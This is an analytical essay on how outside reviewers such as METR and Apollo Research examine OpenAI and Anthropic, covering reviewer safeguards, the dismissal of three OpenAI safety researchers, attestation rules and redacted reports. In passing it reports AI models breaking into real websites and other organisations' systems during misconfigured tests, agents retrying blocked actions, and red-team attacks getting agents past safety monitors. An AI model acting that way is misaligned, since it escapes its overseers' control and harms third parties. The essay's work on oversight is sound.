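OpenAI uses several of these safeguards in its pilot with Transluce. It supplies the devices and the workspace, and screens each reviewer for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's announcement of the terms. A non-disclosure agreement binds the reviewer, though a court may still order records to be handed over. The company can also redact secrets from a report before it is published.

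Limiting reviewers to the least access necessary is the hardest of these safeguards to combine with a real investigation, because a reviewer can't say in advance which files will matter. Giving reviewers access similar to an employee's is a sensible compromise, though that access is quite broad if the employee is senior.

Some safeguards also let the company watch the review. A log that would catch a reviewer copying training code also shows when the reviewer starts reading about a particular incident, so managers who see the log can prepare their answers. Lawyers who screen the reviewer's notes see the findings early. Charnock and colleagues mention having a third party hold the notes in escrow instead of having lawyers review them. A company could also let only its security team read the logs, and let that team report only suspected breaches. Without some such barrier, reviewers who fear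 tipping off the company may avoid the searches that matter most.

### Do cooling-off periods keep secrets from rivals?

OpenAI lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for its November assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend a delay before a reviewer can join a competitor, and point to American precedents. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Senior members of an audit team may not move straight into a top financial job at the client.

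The precedents support this less well than they seem to, because both rules only stop people from joining a firm they examined. The rules exist so that an examiner won't go easy on a future employer, and they don't stop an examiner from joining a competing bank. Protecting secrets requires a ban on working for competitors. That is a heavier burden in AI, because rival developers are among the most likely employers for someone with a reviewer's skills. A year's exclusion could deter good people unless somebody pays them for the lost options. Such a ban may also be hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. The American rules for examiners and auditors avoid this problem because Congress wrote them into statute.

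A delay works better the faster a secret loses its value. If the secret loses half its value every six months, a quarter remains after a year. A release date is worthless once the model is out, and a security flaw is worthless once the company has fixed it. A good training method could stay useful for years, and so could a general sense of which research directions succeed. A cooling-off period therefore protects plans and figures fairly well but protects methods only weakly.

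### One overheard figure

A reviewer studying how a company monitors its agents might sit in on a planning meeting where a researcher mentions in passing how many chips the next training run will use and for how long. A rival who learned this could estimate how large the next model will be and when to expect it.

Vetting doesn't help here, because the reviewer is honest and the company invited them. Restricted permissions would have kept the reviewer out of the planning file, but they don't apply to speech. A separate office keeps the reviewer from overhearing chatter in the corridor, but not from hearing what is said in the meeting. The company's laptop and its logs record the number only if the reviewer types it in. If the reviewer writes the number down, someone screening the notes may delete it, but the reviewer will still know it.

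After that, whether the figure stays secret depends on the reviewer. A non-disclosure agreement gives them a strong reason not to pass it on, but if forty people were in the room, the company would struggle to prove who leaked it. Training like METR's helps more against the more likely failure, which is the reviewer telling a friend that the next generation will be a big jump. The rule that only people on the project may know its secrets should keep the figure from the reviewer's own colleagues. If the reviewer joins a rival a year later, the run will probably be over and the figure of little use.

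Only keeping the number out of the meeting would have stopped the reviewer from learning it. The company could discuss its plans for computing power as a separate item and ask the reviewer to leave for it. This would do little harm to a review of monitoring, but it would seriously weaken a review of how fast AI is speeding up the company's research, because computing power is part of the evidence.

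The safeguards are strongest against theft of the model's weights, which would do the public more harm than the theft of any other secret. The reviewer's permissions might not include copying the weights at all, a company laptop can block the transfer, and a log should show a very large file being moved. The safeguards are weakest for facts small enough to remember, which mostly matter to competitors.

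A report on a security flaw falls in between, because it is short enough to remember and dangerous until the company fixes the flaw. METR tested Anthropic's monitors for three weeks in March and then gave the company a 26-page report. Only some of METR's own staff received even a redacted version. When METR announced the exercise, Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses but not all. The exercise also produced records of successful attacks and a collection of attack ideas, which would have helped anyone trying to get an agent past the same monitors. Keeping the report from most of METR's staff was the right decision, but it meant fewer colleagues could check the work.

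### How much risk does a reviewer add?

Working on site is safer than remote access in one important way, because the company can keep the reviewer's credentials on its own machines. A remote tester needs credentials that work over the internet, from a network the company doesn't control. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who steals such access might take a model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor, especially if the tester can reach the model's internals. METR's stolen key shows how ordinary the theft of credentials can be. But a reviewer on site hears and sees more, so more of the risk comes from what people remember and less from what thieves can copy. That is a good trade for the public, since a stolen model could do far more damage than a leaked compute figure, though a company worried mainly about its rivals may see it differently.

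Remote testing also carries a risk unrelated to secrets. OpenAI has described a test by the security company Irregular in which a misconfigured environment gave models access to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. This is a poor argument for keeping tests in-house, because Anthropic has disclosed three cases in which misconfigured environments let its own models break into other organisations' systems.

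An embedded reviewer is better compared to an employee than to a remote tester, because a company already trusts its employees with the same material. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strong enough restrictions, a reviewer could in some respects be less of a threat to trade secrets than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. That seems right for most of what a reviewer sees. Suppose 200 employees can read a set of incident logs, and the company opens them to six reviewers, the size of the teams from METR and Apollo Research. If a reviewer is as likely to leak as an employee, the risk of an inside leak rises by about 3%. If reviewers are ten times as likely to leak, it rises by about 30%. But if only ten people know a secret, adding six equally trustworthy reviewers raises the risk by 60%. A company therefore has much better reason to withhold its few closest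 secrets than material that hundreds of its employees can already read.

Reviewers and employees also have different reasons to keep quiet. Employees often own shares in the company and lose money if a leak harms it. Reviewers generally shouldn't own any. Apollo Research undertakes in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to exclude anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. This protects the reviewer's judgement but removes one motive for discretion. However, an evaluator depends on the trust of several companies, and a single proven leak could end its access to all of them, whereas an employee who leaks may lose one job.

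The fear of leaks is based more on reasoning than on experience. Charnock and colleagues cite no case of an evaluator leaking a developer's secrets in describing the risk, and as far as METR can tell, none of its near-misses led to a leak. This is only mildly reassuring, because embedded review at AI companies began in March 2026, and if a reviewer mentioned a figure over dinner, there would probably be no record of it.

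The companies were already exposed to state-backed hackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report from early December that both companies lack adequate protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

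The companies know that foreign intelligence services are interested in them. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. A foreign service could try to recruit a reviewer, but it could also try to recruit any of the employees who know as much, or break in over the network.

Criminals are different. If a company can keep them out but a small nonprofit can't, the nonprofit's copy of a key or a transcript gives them a new way in. The hackers who went after METR in May seem to have been attackers of this kind. The remedy is for reviewers to do their sensitive work on the company's machines and take nothing home. Both companies' arrangements already allow for this by supplying equipment and workspace. Once reviewers work that way, the danger of theft is a weak reason to refuse them a file that hundreds of employees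 can open.

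## What staff may tell reviewers and the dismissals at OpenAI

An AI company can decide in advance which files a reviewer sees and redact names or numbers in them. It has much less control over what its staff tell the reviewer. If an engineer mentions that an alarm has been broken since the spring, the company can't take the remark back.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's November assessments can include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work under review. The usefulness of those discussions will depend on what the staff feel free to say.

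### What staff know that the files leave out

An incident log records only the alarms that somebody thought worth logging. It leaves out things that nobody is responsible for writing down, such as that the night shift mutes a noisy alarm, or that the only person who understood a certain filter left in June. A reviewer who asks an engineer what they would test first may learn in five minutes what would take weeks to find in the logs.

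Charnock and colleagues list several ways to learn from staff: interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels. These methods differ in how much they let the company shape the answer. A questionnaire gives managers and lawyers time to polish the reply, while in an interview the reviewer can follow up a hesitation at once. A demonstration can reveal problems that staff didn't know about either. For example, an engineer showing a reviewer how the company responds to an alarm may find that one of the steps no longer works.

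Staff may also tell a reviewer about worries they haven't taken to management. A manager decides on their pay and promotion, and may run the project they are worried about. A reviewer has no such power and usually understands the technical point. Engineers can also bring a reviewer a hunch, while complaining to a manager tends to commit them to a claim. If one engineer on each of three teams has noticed agents retrying blocked actions, each may think it is a minor problem on their own team, and the reviewer may be the first person to hear about all three cases.

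Companies have reason to worry about what staff tell reviewers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear a review will uncover improprieties that bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. Conversations also stray easily beyond the agreed scope, and an engineer who came to explain a monitor may end up complaining about a rushed release. A company can send a manager to sit in, brief staff on what to avoid, or limit whom the reviewer may talk to, as OpenAI has done with its approved list for Apollo Research. These measures all reduce leaks, but they also make staff less candid.

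Employees can be wrong, too. They misremember, they may know only their own part of the company, and some have grudges. A reviewer should treat an employee's remark as a lead to check.

### When a reviewer makes people quieter

If an outsider reads a shared channel, an engineer who would normally write "this monitor is useless" there may put it more mildly or phone a colleague instead. Even an engineer with nothing to hide may do this, because people don't want a careless sentence of theirs to turn up in a public report.

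This harms the company as well as the review. If staff make the complaint by phone instead of in the channel, the next engineer who searches the channel for known faults won't find it, and neither will the company's own risk staff. In a bad case, the company could know less about its problems than it did before the reviewer arrived.

Reviewers can watch for this. If messages about incidents fall by half in the week reviewers join a channel, while the number of alarms stays the same, staff have probably moved the discussion elsewhere. Staff may also relax as they get used to a reviewer, which favours stays of several months. But much depends on what employees think will happen to them afterwards, which OpenAI's staff had reason to consider in October 2026.

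### Three dismissals

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. The Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI confirmed the departures, and a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

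Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and each posted an explanation on X. They described quite different circumstances.

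Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" and said he had received no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the letter, the researchers said Korbak believed he was acting within OpenAI's policies and norms. They called the incident and the investigation "without precedent" and said OpenAI was developing its internal policies as events unfolded. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, gives the longest extracts from the letter.

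Balesni had been working with people at other companies on monitorability, the effort to keep AI models' behaviour and reasoning open to inspection. According to the letter, OpenAI board members and executives supported this work, and Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

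Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. She said she had opened one sensitive email by accident and had let the executive know within minutes.

All three denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had published a story on September 1 about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. CNBC noted that all three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or in favour of slowing frontier AI development.

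OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it does not dismiss people for that, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the "pattern of misconduct" went further than sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo from a research leader praised the three for their contributions to safety and agreed with their requests in the letter for embedded auditors, models that people can monitor, and open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside experts.

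The Associated Press story that ABC News carried that day quotes both sides but has no statement from METR.

### What outsiders can and can't tell

OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three researchers mishandled. It did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had broken, how the dismissals came about, or how the company protects staff who raise safety concerns. The Journal's sources mentioned an outside safety organisation, but it was Korbak who named METR, in describing his own case. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in when Fortune asked. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny's sources reported no outside review of either side's account.

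The two accounts could both be true, at least for Korbak. He could have sincerely believed he was doing his job, and OpenAI could have found a message that broke a written rule. If the company was still working out its policies during the investigation, a contact person could easily have broken one without knowing it. OpenAI could answer that uncertainty about the rules was a reason to ask first.

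The evidence on retaliation is also ambiguous. The three had spoken publicly about safety shortly before they lost their jobs, and Korbak said he got no written reason. But safety researchers often speak publicly about safety, so the timing is weak evidence. OpenAI gave Wang and Korbak different reasons, which is consistent with separate breaches of policy but also with a company looking for pretexts. Outsiders can't responsibly choose between these explanations without the investigation's findings. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, is well placed to have someone independent read those findings.

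OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses a later account by one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner said the personnel department had warned him for sharing a memo on security weaknesses with the board. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details, which he called normal practice. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

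Both Aschenbrenner and Balesni said they had removed sensitive information from material before sharing it with outside experts. Their accounts don't prove that the sharing was allowed. But OpenAI and some of its safety researchers seem to have disagreed twice, two years apart, about how to distinguish ordinary collaboration from a leak. A company that wants its staff to talk to reviewers needs to define that difference in writing.

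### What other employees may conclude

The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled and described their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, and they no longer worked with the people they were describing. But the fear is plausible whichever side is right, because an employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not which information, can't tell which answers are safe to give a reviewer.

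Even a small risk of being fired would lead many people to give reviewers polite, vague answers. Suppose an engineer thinks that each frank conversation with a reviewer carries a 1 in 200 chance of getting them fired. Over ten conversations the risk is about 5%, and the engineer gains nothing personally by taking it.

The contact person has the most to fear. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint dedicated liaisons to coordinate reviews and save time. Korbak had roughly this role. During an investigation, a liaison may answer dozens of questions a day, often quickly. If any answer might later count as misconduct, a careful liaison will refer every question to a lawyer. In the six-day investigation of the break-in, a day's delay on each important question would have used up much of the visit.

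Embedded review should make it easier for worried employees to speak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a 2024 open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. An embedded reviewer is already bound to secrecy, so an employee could raise concerns with someone independent without telling the press or a competitor. This only works if the company permits the conversation, especially since whistleblower laws may not cover it.

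OpenAI may have good reasons to say little about the three former employees. They have some claim to privacy, and describing the information in detail could reveal it. But the company could publish a general rule without mentioning them. It could, for example, let staff answer any question within a review's scope unless the material carries a particular marking, and promise not to penalize honest mistakes about what is allowed. Engineers would then know the rules before they talk to a reviewer.

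The researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR. In November it reported that it had recently stress-tested its monitors with METR, and it signed METR up for a new assessment. OpenAI gave its assessors narrow access, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals, and it may have planned narrow access from the start.

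### How the attestation rule works

Even when staff speak freely to reviewers, the public may never learn what they said. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, the reviewers can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or the reviewers can establish it independently. An attestation is a formal statement by the company that something is true, which reviewers may cite. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research published these terms for its own pilot, and the other three organisations may have agreed to different ones.

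Imagine that an engineer truthfully tells a reviewer over lunch that the program that monitors internal agents was down for four days in September while the team moved it to new servers, and that nobody later checked what the agents had done during that time.

The reviewer first looks for records. If the agents' logs show thousands of sessions during those four days and the monitor's records show none, the reviewer has established the gap without relying on the engineer. The report can include the gap unless OpenAI has grounds to redact it as confidential. The second remark is harder to confirm, because a check that nobody made leaves no record. The reviewer could search the place where staff normally file such checks and report finding nothing there, which is a weaker statement than saying that nobody made the check.

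Suppose OpenAI deleted the September logs after thirty days, or the logs belong to a model outside the agreed scope. The reviewer then has to ask the company for an attestation. If OpenAI signs, the reviewer can describe the gap in the report and cite the company. If OpenAI declines, the reviewer can mention the refusal but not what the engineer said, so the public won't learn about the gap even though the engineer, the reviewer and the company may all know about it.

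### What a refusal tells the reader

How much a reader can infer from OpenAI's refusal depends on which statement the reviewer asked it to sign. For example, a reader might start by thinking there is a 20% chance that monitoring had a gap.

If the reviewer asks the company to attest that monitoring *failed*, a company with no gap will always refuse, because the statement is false. A company with a gap might refuse three times out of four. After a refusal, the reader's estimate should be

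(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 16%.

The refusal has made the company look slightly better.

If the reviewer instead asks the company to attest that monitoring ran *without interruption*, an honest company with a gap has to refuse. A company without one might still refuse three times out of ten, because its lawyers dislike formal promises. The estimate then becomes

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%.

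Reviewers should ask the company to sign the reassuring statement and, if it can't, leave it to explain why. Apollo Research's published wording seems to allow this, but it doesn't settle how precisely reviewers may describe the statement that OpenAI refused to sign, which matters just as much. A reader learns far more from "OpenAI declined to attest that its monitors ran throughout September" than from "OpenAI declined one attestation about monitoring".

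Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If four engineers moved the monitor to its new servers, managers who are asked about those four days have four suspects, and an approved list of interviewees may narrow them down further. Reviewers could avoid exposing a source by submitting a standard set of statements before the first interview, including whether monitoring ran continuously and whether somebody read every serious alert.

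### Does the rule silence too much?

The rule protects readers from rumour and the company from a single employee who is mistaken or resentful. It may also protect employees, who may talk more freely if they know a reviewer can't simply print their remarks, as officials do when they speak to journalists off the record.

The loss need not be large for most factual remarks. If an engineer says a monitor is easy to fool, the reviewer can attack the monitor and publish how often it failed, which is better evidence than the engineer's opinion. Remarks about how people behave are much harder to replace, because reviewers can learn about pressure, fatigue and neglected warnings only from staff. No test can confirm that a team has stopped raising a problem because nobody listened, and a company is unlikely to sign a statement saying so.

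Other reviewers have published employees' remarks, such as METR with an Anthropic employee's comment on reward hacking. Under Apollo Research's terms, a similar remark by an OpenAI employee would need either the company's signature or independent confirmation.

How much the rule limits a review therefore depends on what else the reviewer can see. A reviewer with access close to an employee's could check most factual remarks against records, and the rule would mainly filter out gossip. Apollo Research has much less access. OpenAI decides which records its reviewers can use to confirm a remark and whether to attest to it, so it can keep many true remarks out of the report by withholding both. The right to report a refusal is a check on this, but a weak one if the report can't describe what OpenAI refused to sign.

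One modest improvement would be to let reviewers publish a remark, labelled as unconfirmed and without naming anyone, if several employees on different teams had made it separately. A statement such as "Five of the twelve people we interviewed said they had stopped reporting minor incidents" would reveal no trade secret, and it couldn't come from just one person with a grudge.

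## What reviewers may publish and what the company may remove

The public learns what a reviewer found from a report, which the company reads first. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure: no mention of the review, a statement that it took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any advice the company has not yet acted on. Even a detailed report can leave out a lot, because the 2026 agreements generally let the company redact it.

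### From draft to publication

The company usually receives the draft before publication. For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR sent the four participating companies a draft one week ahead and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It still made small corrections and additions after they commented. A reviewer can easily misread a log or confuse two systems, and the company is well placed to notice such mistakes.

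The company's fact-check can also obscure what the reviewer first found. If the company fixes a fault after reading the draft, it may want the reviewer to describe only the corrected version. METR (2026) handled this well in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risk of its models automating research. METR thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because later evidence showed that the model, Opus 4.6, couldn't do such work in key fields. Anthropic planned to revise its text, so METR wrote a second review to match the expected changes. It published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers could see the fault as well as the correction.

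The company then marks what it wants removed. Apollo Research and Transluce describe OpenAI as having a right to *request* redactions, which implies that the reviewer can argue. Transluce can take disputes over redactions, like disputes over access, to OpenAI's executives and safety committee. Transluce's published terms do not specify who decides if the two still disagree. Transluce would presumably have to accept the redaction, because its staff have agreed to keep OpenAI's secrets, and then tell readers that it had done so.

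Press accounts of Anthropic's terms can seem to conflict, since Boero stressed that the company had no veto and EconoTimes stressed that it could require redactions. According to METR, the terms of its November assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic therefore had no general right to stop the report, but it could remove a great deal from it.

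Even this was a marked change from the terms of a few weeks earlier. On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. METR's staff were already working on the November assessment by then, so METR was writing about Anthropic under two quite different sets of rules.

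### Secrets, evidence and conclusions

Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "The monitor on the Cedar training run, which uses 60,000 chips, missed 30 of our 100 trial attacks, so we do not accept the company's claim that its monitoring is reliable."

If the company removes the name of the run and the number of chips, it removes a secret. Readers lose nothing they need.

If the company removes the 30 missed attacks from the published review, readers still learn that the reviewer was dissatisfied, but they lose the evidence they need to judge whether the reviewer was right. Some might think a monitor that catches 70% of attacks is quite good if the company has other defences behind it. Readers also can't compare the figure with next year's.

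If the company removes the last clause and its figure, it removes the conclusion. Readers who find nothing alarming in the rest of the report will probably assume that the monitoring passed.

The company's right to redact is meant to protect information about its chips. Removing evidence can also be reasonable, for example if the details would help somebody repeat the attacks. Removing the conclusion is much harder to justify, since a general judgement gives a rival nothing to copy. An attacker might learn from it that the monitor is weak, but the company could address that by delaying publication until it has repaired the monitor.

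A company's narrow right to redact helps less when the secret is also evidence. The number of chips is a detail in a review of monitoring, but in a review of whether AI is speeding up a company's research, readers can't judge the conclusion without knowing how much computing power has grown, because that growth is an obvious rival explanation for faster progress. The company still has a sound reason to withhold this information. METR faced this problem at Anthropic in the autumn.

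### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's November 5 assessment is the fullest public result so far from a review with deep access. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. METR listed some of what it saw: measurements from different kinds of training, the computing power each used, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

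METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

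METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the material was confidential and could help competitors move faster. That reason is believable and isn't only about profit. If the danger is that AI research is going too fast, publishing what speeds it up would add to the danger. But nobody outside can check that each removal served this purpose.

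METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that the table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but admitted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Readers must take more on trust for some conclusions than for others. They can examine the estimate of the pace quite closely, partly because Anthropic let METR include internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos model. The internal models' scores make that argument untenable, and outsiders could not have worked this out for themselves if Anthropic had withheld the scores.

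The cause of the acceleration is harder to check. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but Anthropic regards details of its computing power as commercially sensitive, so readers probably can't repeat that part of the analysis. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public has little besides METR's judgment to go on when asking whether research will keep speeding up, which is the most important question for anyone planning ahead.

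METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, since another competent team might have read the same files and settled on 1.5. METR's conclusion is more persuasive because, as Mowshowitz noted, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration before seeing the evidence.

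### Did Anthropic remove anything because it was embarrassing?

A second document that METR published the same day suggests that Anthropic did not use its right to hide awkward comparisons. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

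The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because it bears on whether Anthropic had reached a point at which its own policy calls for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in her own commentary that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed.

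Anthropic could have redacted the private wording as non-public information, but it let METR use it. No outsider with only the public report could have made the comparison. This is about the best evidence available that a reviewer with private access can correct a company's account of itself even when the company has the right to redact.

This is a mild test, though, because faster improvement is not obviously bad news for a company that sells models, and Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do with a finding likely to drive away customers or bring a lawsuit.

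### Conclusions that rest on private facts

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposes sorting reports like these by whether their conclusions rely on facts that the reports leave out. If they do, he calls the process "evidence-laundering", in which the reviewer turns private evidence into a conclusion that the company can allow people to see. He doesn't mean this as an insult and expects to choose a kinder term.

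Reviewers launder evidence when they give readers only a verdict, such as "on the basis of private information, we consider the monitoring adequate." Writing "the monitor missed 30 of 100 attacks" avoids this because it gives readers the fact itself. They can't repeat the test, but they need only believe that the reviewer isn't lying about the result.

Shlegeris classified METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as resting on private company facts. He considered the *Frontier Risk Report* a slight case of this, because METR had not said which company some of its facts came from. Reviewers also keep secrets. He gave the example of tests for dangerous abilities, where testers often hold back part of the evidence so that nobody can train a model to pass. By the same standard, METR's November assessment is mixed, since its benchmark analysis is largely public and its analysis of bottlenecks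 is not.

A conclusion that rests on published facts is as credible as the argument for it, because readers can follow the reasoning and critics can attack it. Even an obscure or biased reviewer can write a report of this kind, since readers will be able to see any bad inference.

When the facts are private, readers have to rely much more on the reviewer and on the conditions of the review. A narrow question such as "Did the monitor run throughout September?" helps because it leaves the reviewer little room for judgement, unlike "Will research keep speeding up?" It also helps if the reviewer has published unwelcome conclusions about the same company before, as METR did in May. If the company chose which files the reviewer saw, even a scrupulous reviewer may only be passing on the company's selection.

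A second review team can also help. Suppose a careful team misreads such ambiguous evidence one time in five. If two teams work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread it only one time in 25. But if both see the same selection of files, a skewed selection can mislead both, and the second review helps much less than those figures suggest.

Shlegeris treats the choice between the two kinds of report as the central strategic question. If METR had refused to use anything it couldn't publish, it would have had to ignore most of what it found most informative at Anthropic, but if it had published only a verdict, nobody could have checked any of it. Combining a private judgement with a public calculation seems better than either, because readers can see how much the two differ. In November, METR's overall figure of about 2 was close to the public index's 1.9. If METR had announced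 a factor of 5 based on secret evidence, readers would have been right to ask for much more before believing it.

### The terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*

The pilot of February and March 2026 gave the companies other ways to influence what the public read. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose about it, and METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

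The most serious weakness was that a company could leave the pilot for any reason before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore can't tell whether xAI, which is missing from the report, declined to join, wasn't invited or left halfway through.

Letting companies leave a pilot after reading their private reports can make an industry look safer than it is. If two of ten companies have a serious problem and one of those two leaves, readers see one company with a serious problem out of nine, a rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. METR's four named participants all stayed to the end, so there is no sign that anything like this happened. But a company that stays can still benefit from being able to leave, because METR knew that, until the company gave its approval, a quarrel over wording could make METR lose all the private information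 from that company.

METR could remove most of the problem by naming the participants on the first day, so that everybody would notice a departure. Some companies might then refuse to join. Allowing silent withdrawal was probably justified in the first exercise of its kind, when no law required anybody to take part. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and allowing it again would be harder to justify.

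METR also said that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies had affected its editing. It set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It mentioned redactions in the public report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective decision. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were therefore removed without notice to readers.

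METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. Cutting weak claims is good editing, but if METR would have kept flattering claims with equally weak support, the report is tilted slightly towards the companies, and readers cannot measure by how much.

Finally, METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons of companies' capabilities or safety. Shlegeris argues that whether to avoid them depends on what a report is for. Comparisons put pressure on the worst company to improve, but they also discourage every company from sharing information. METR mainly wanted to describe the overall risk from AI agents inside frontier companies, so leaving out a ranking made sense. But without one, customers and lawmakers can't learn from the report whose safeguards are weakest, and the most careful company gets no credit.

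### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

Apollo Research will publish two reports from its four months at OpenAI, one on what training encourages and the other on tests, internal use and whether anybody could detect a model's subversive reasoning. Each report will list the questions Apollo Research could not assess.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The separate attestation rule covers remarks by employees. These terms protect Apollo Research's conclusions much better than its evidence, which is sensible if OpenAI can't allow it to publish both.

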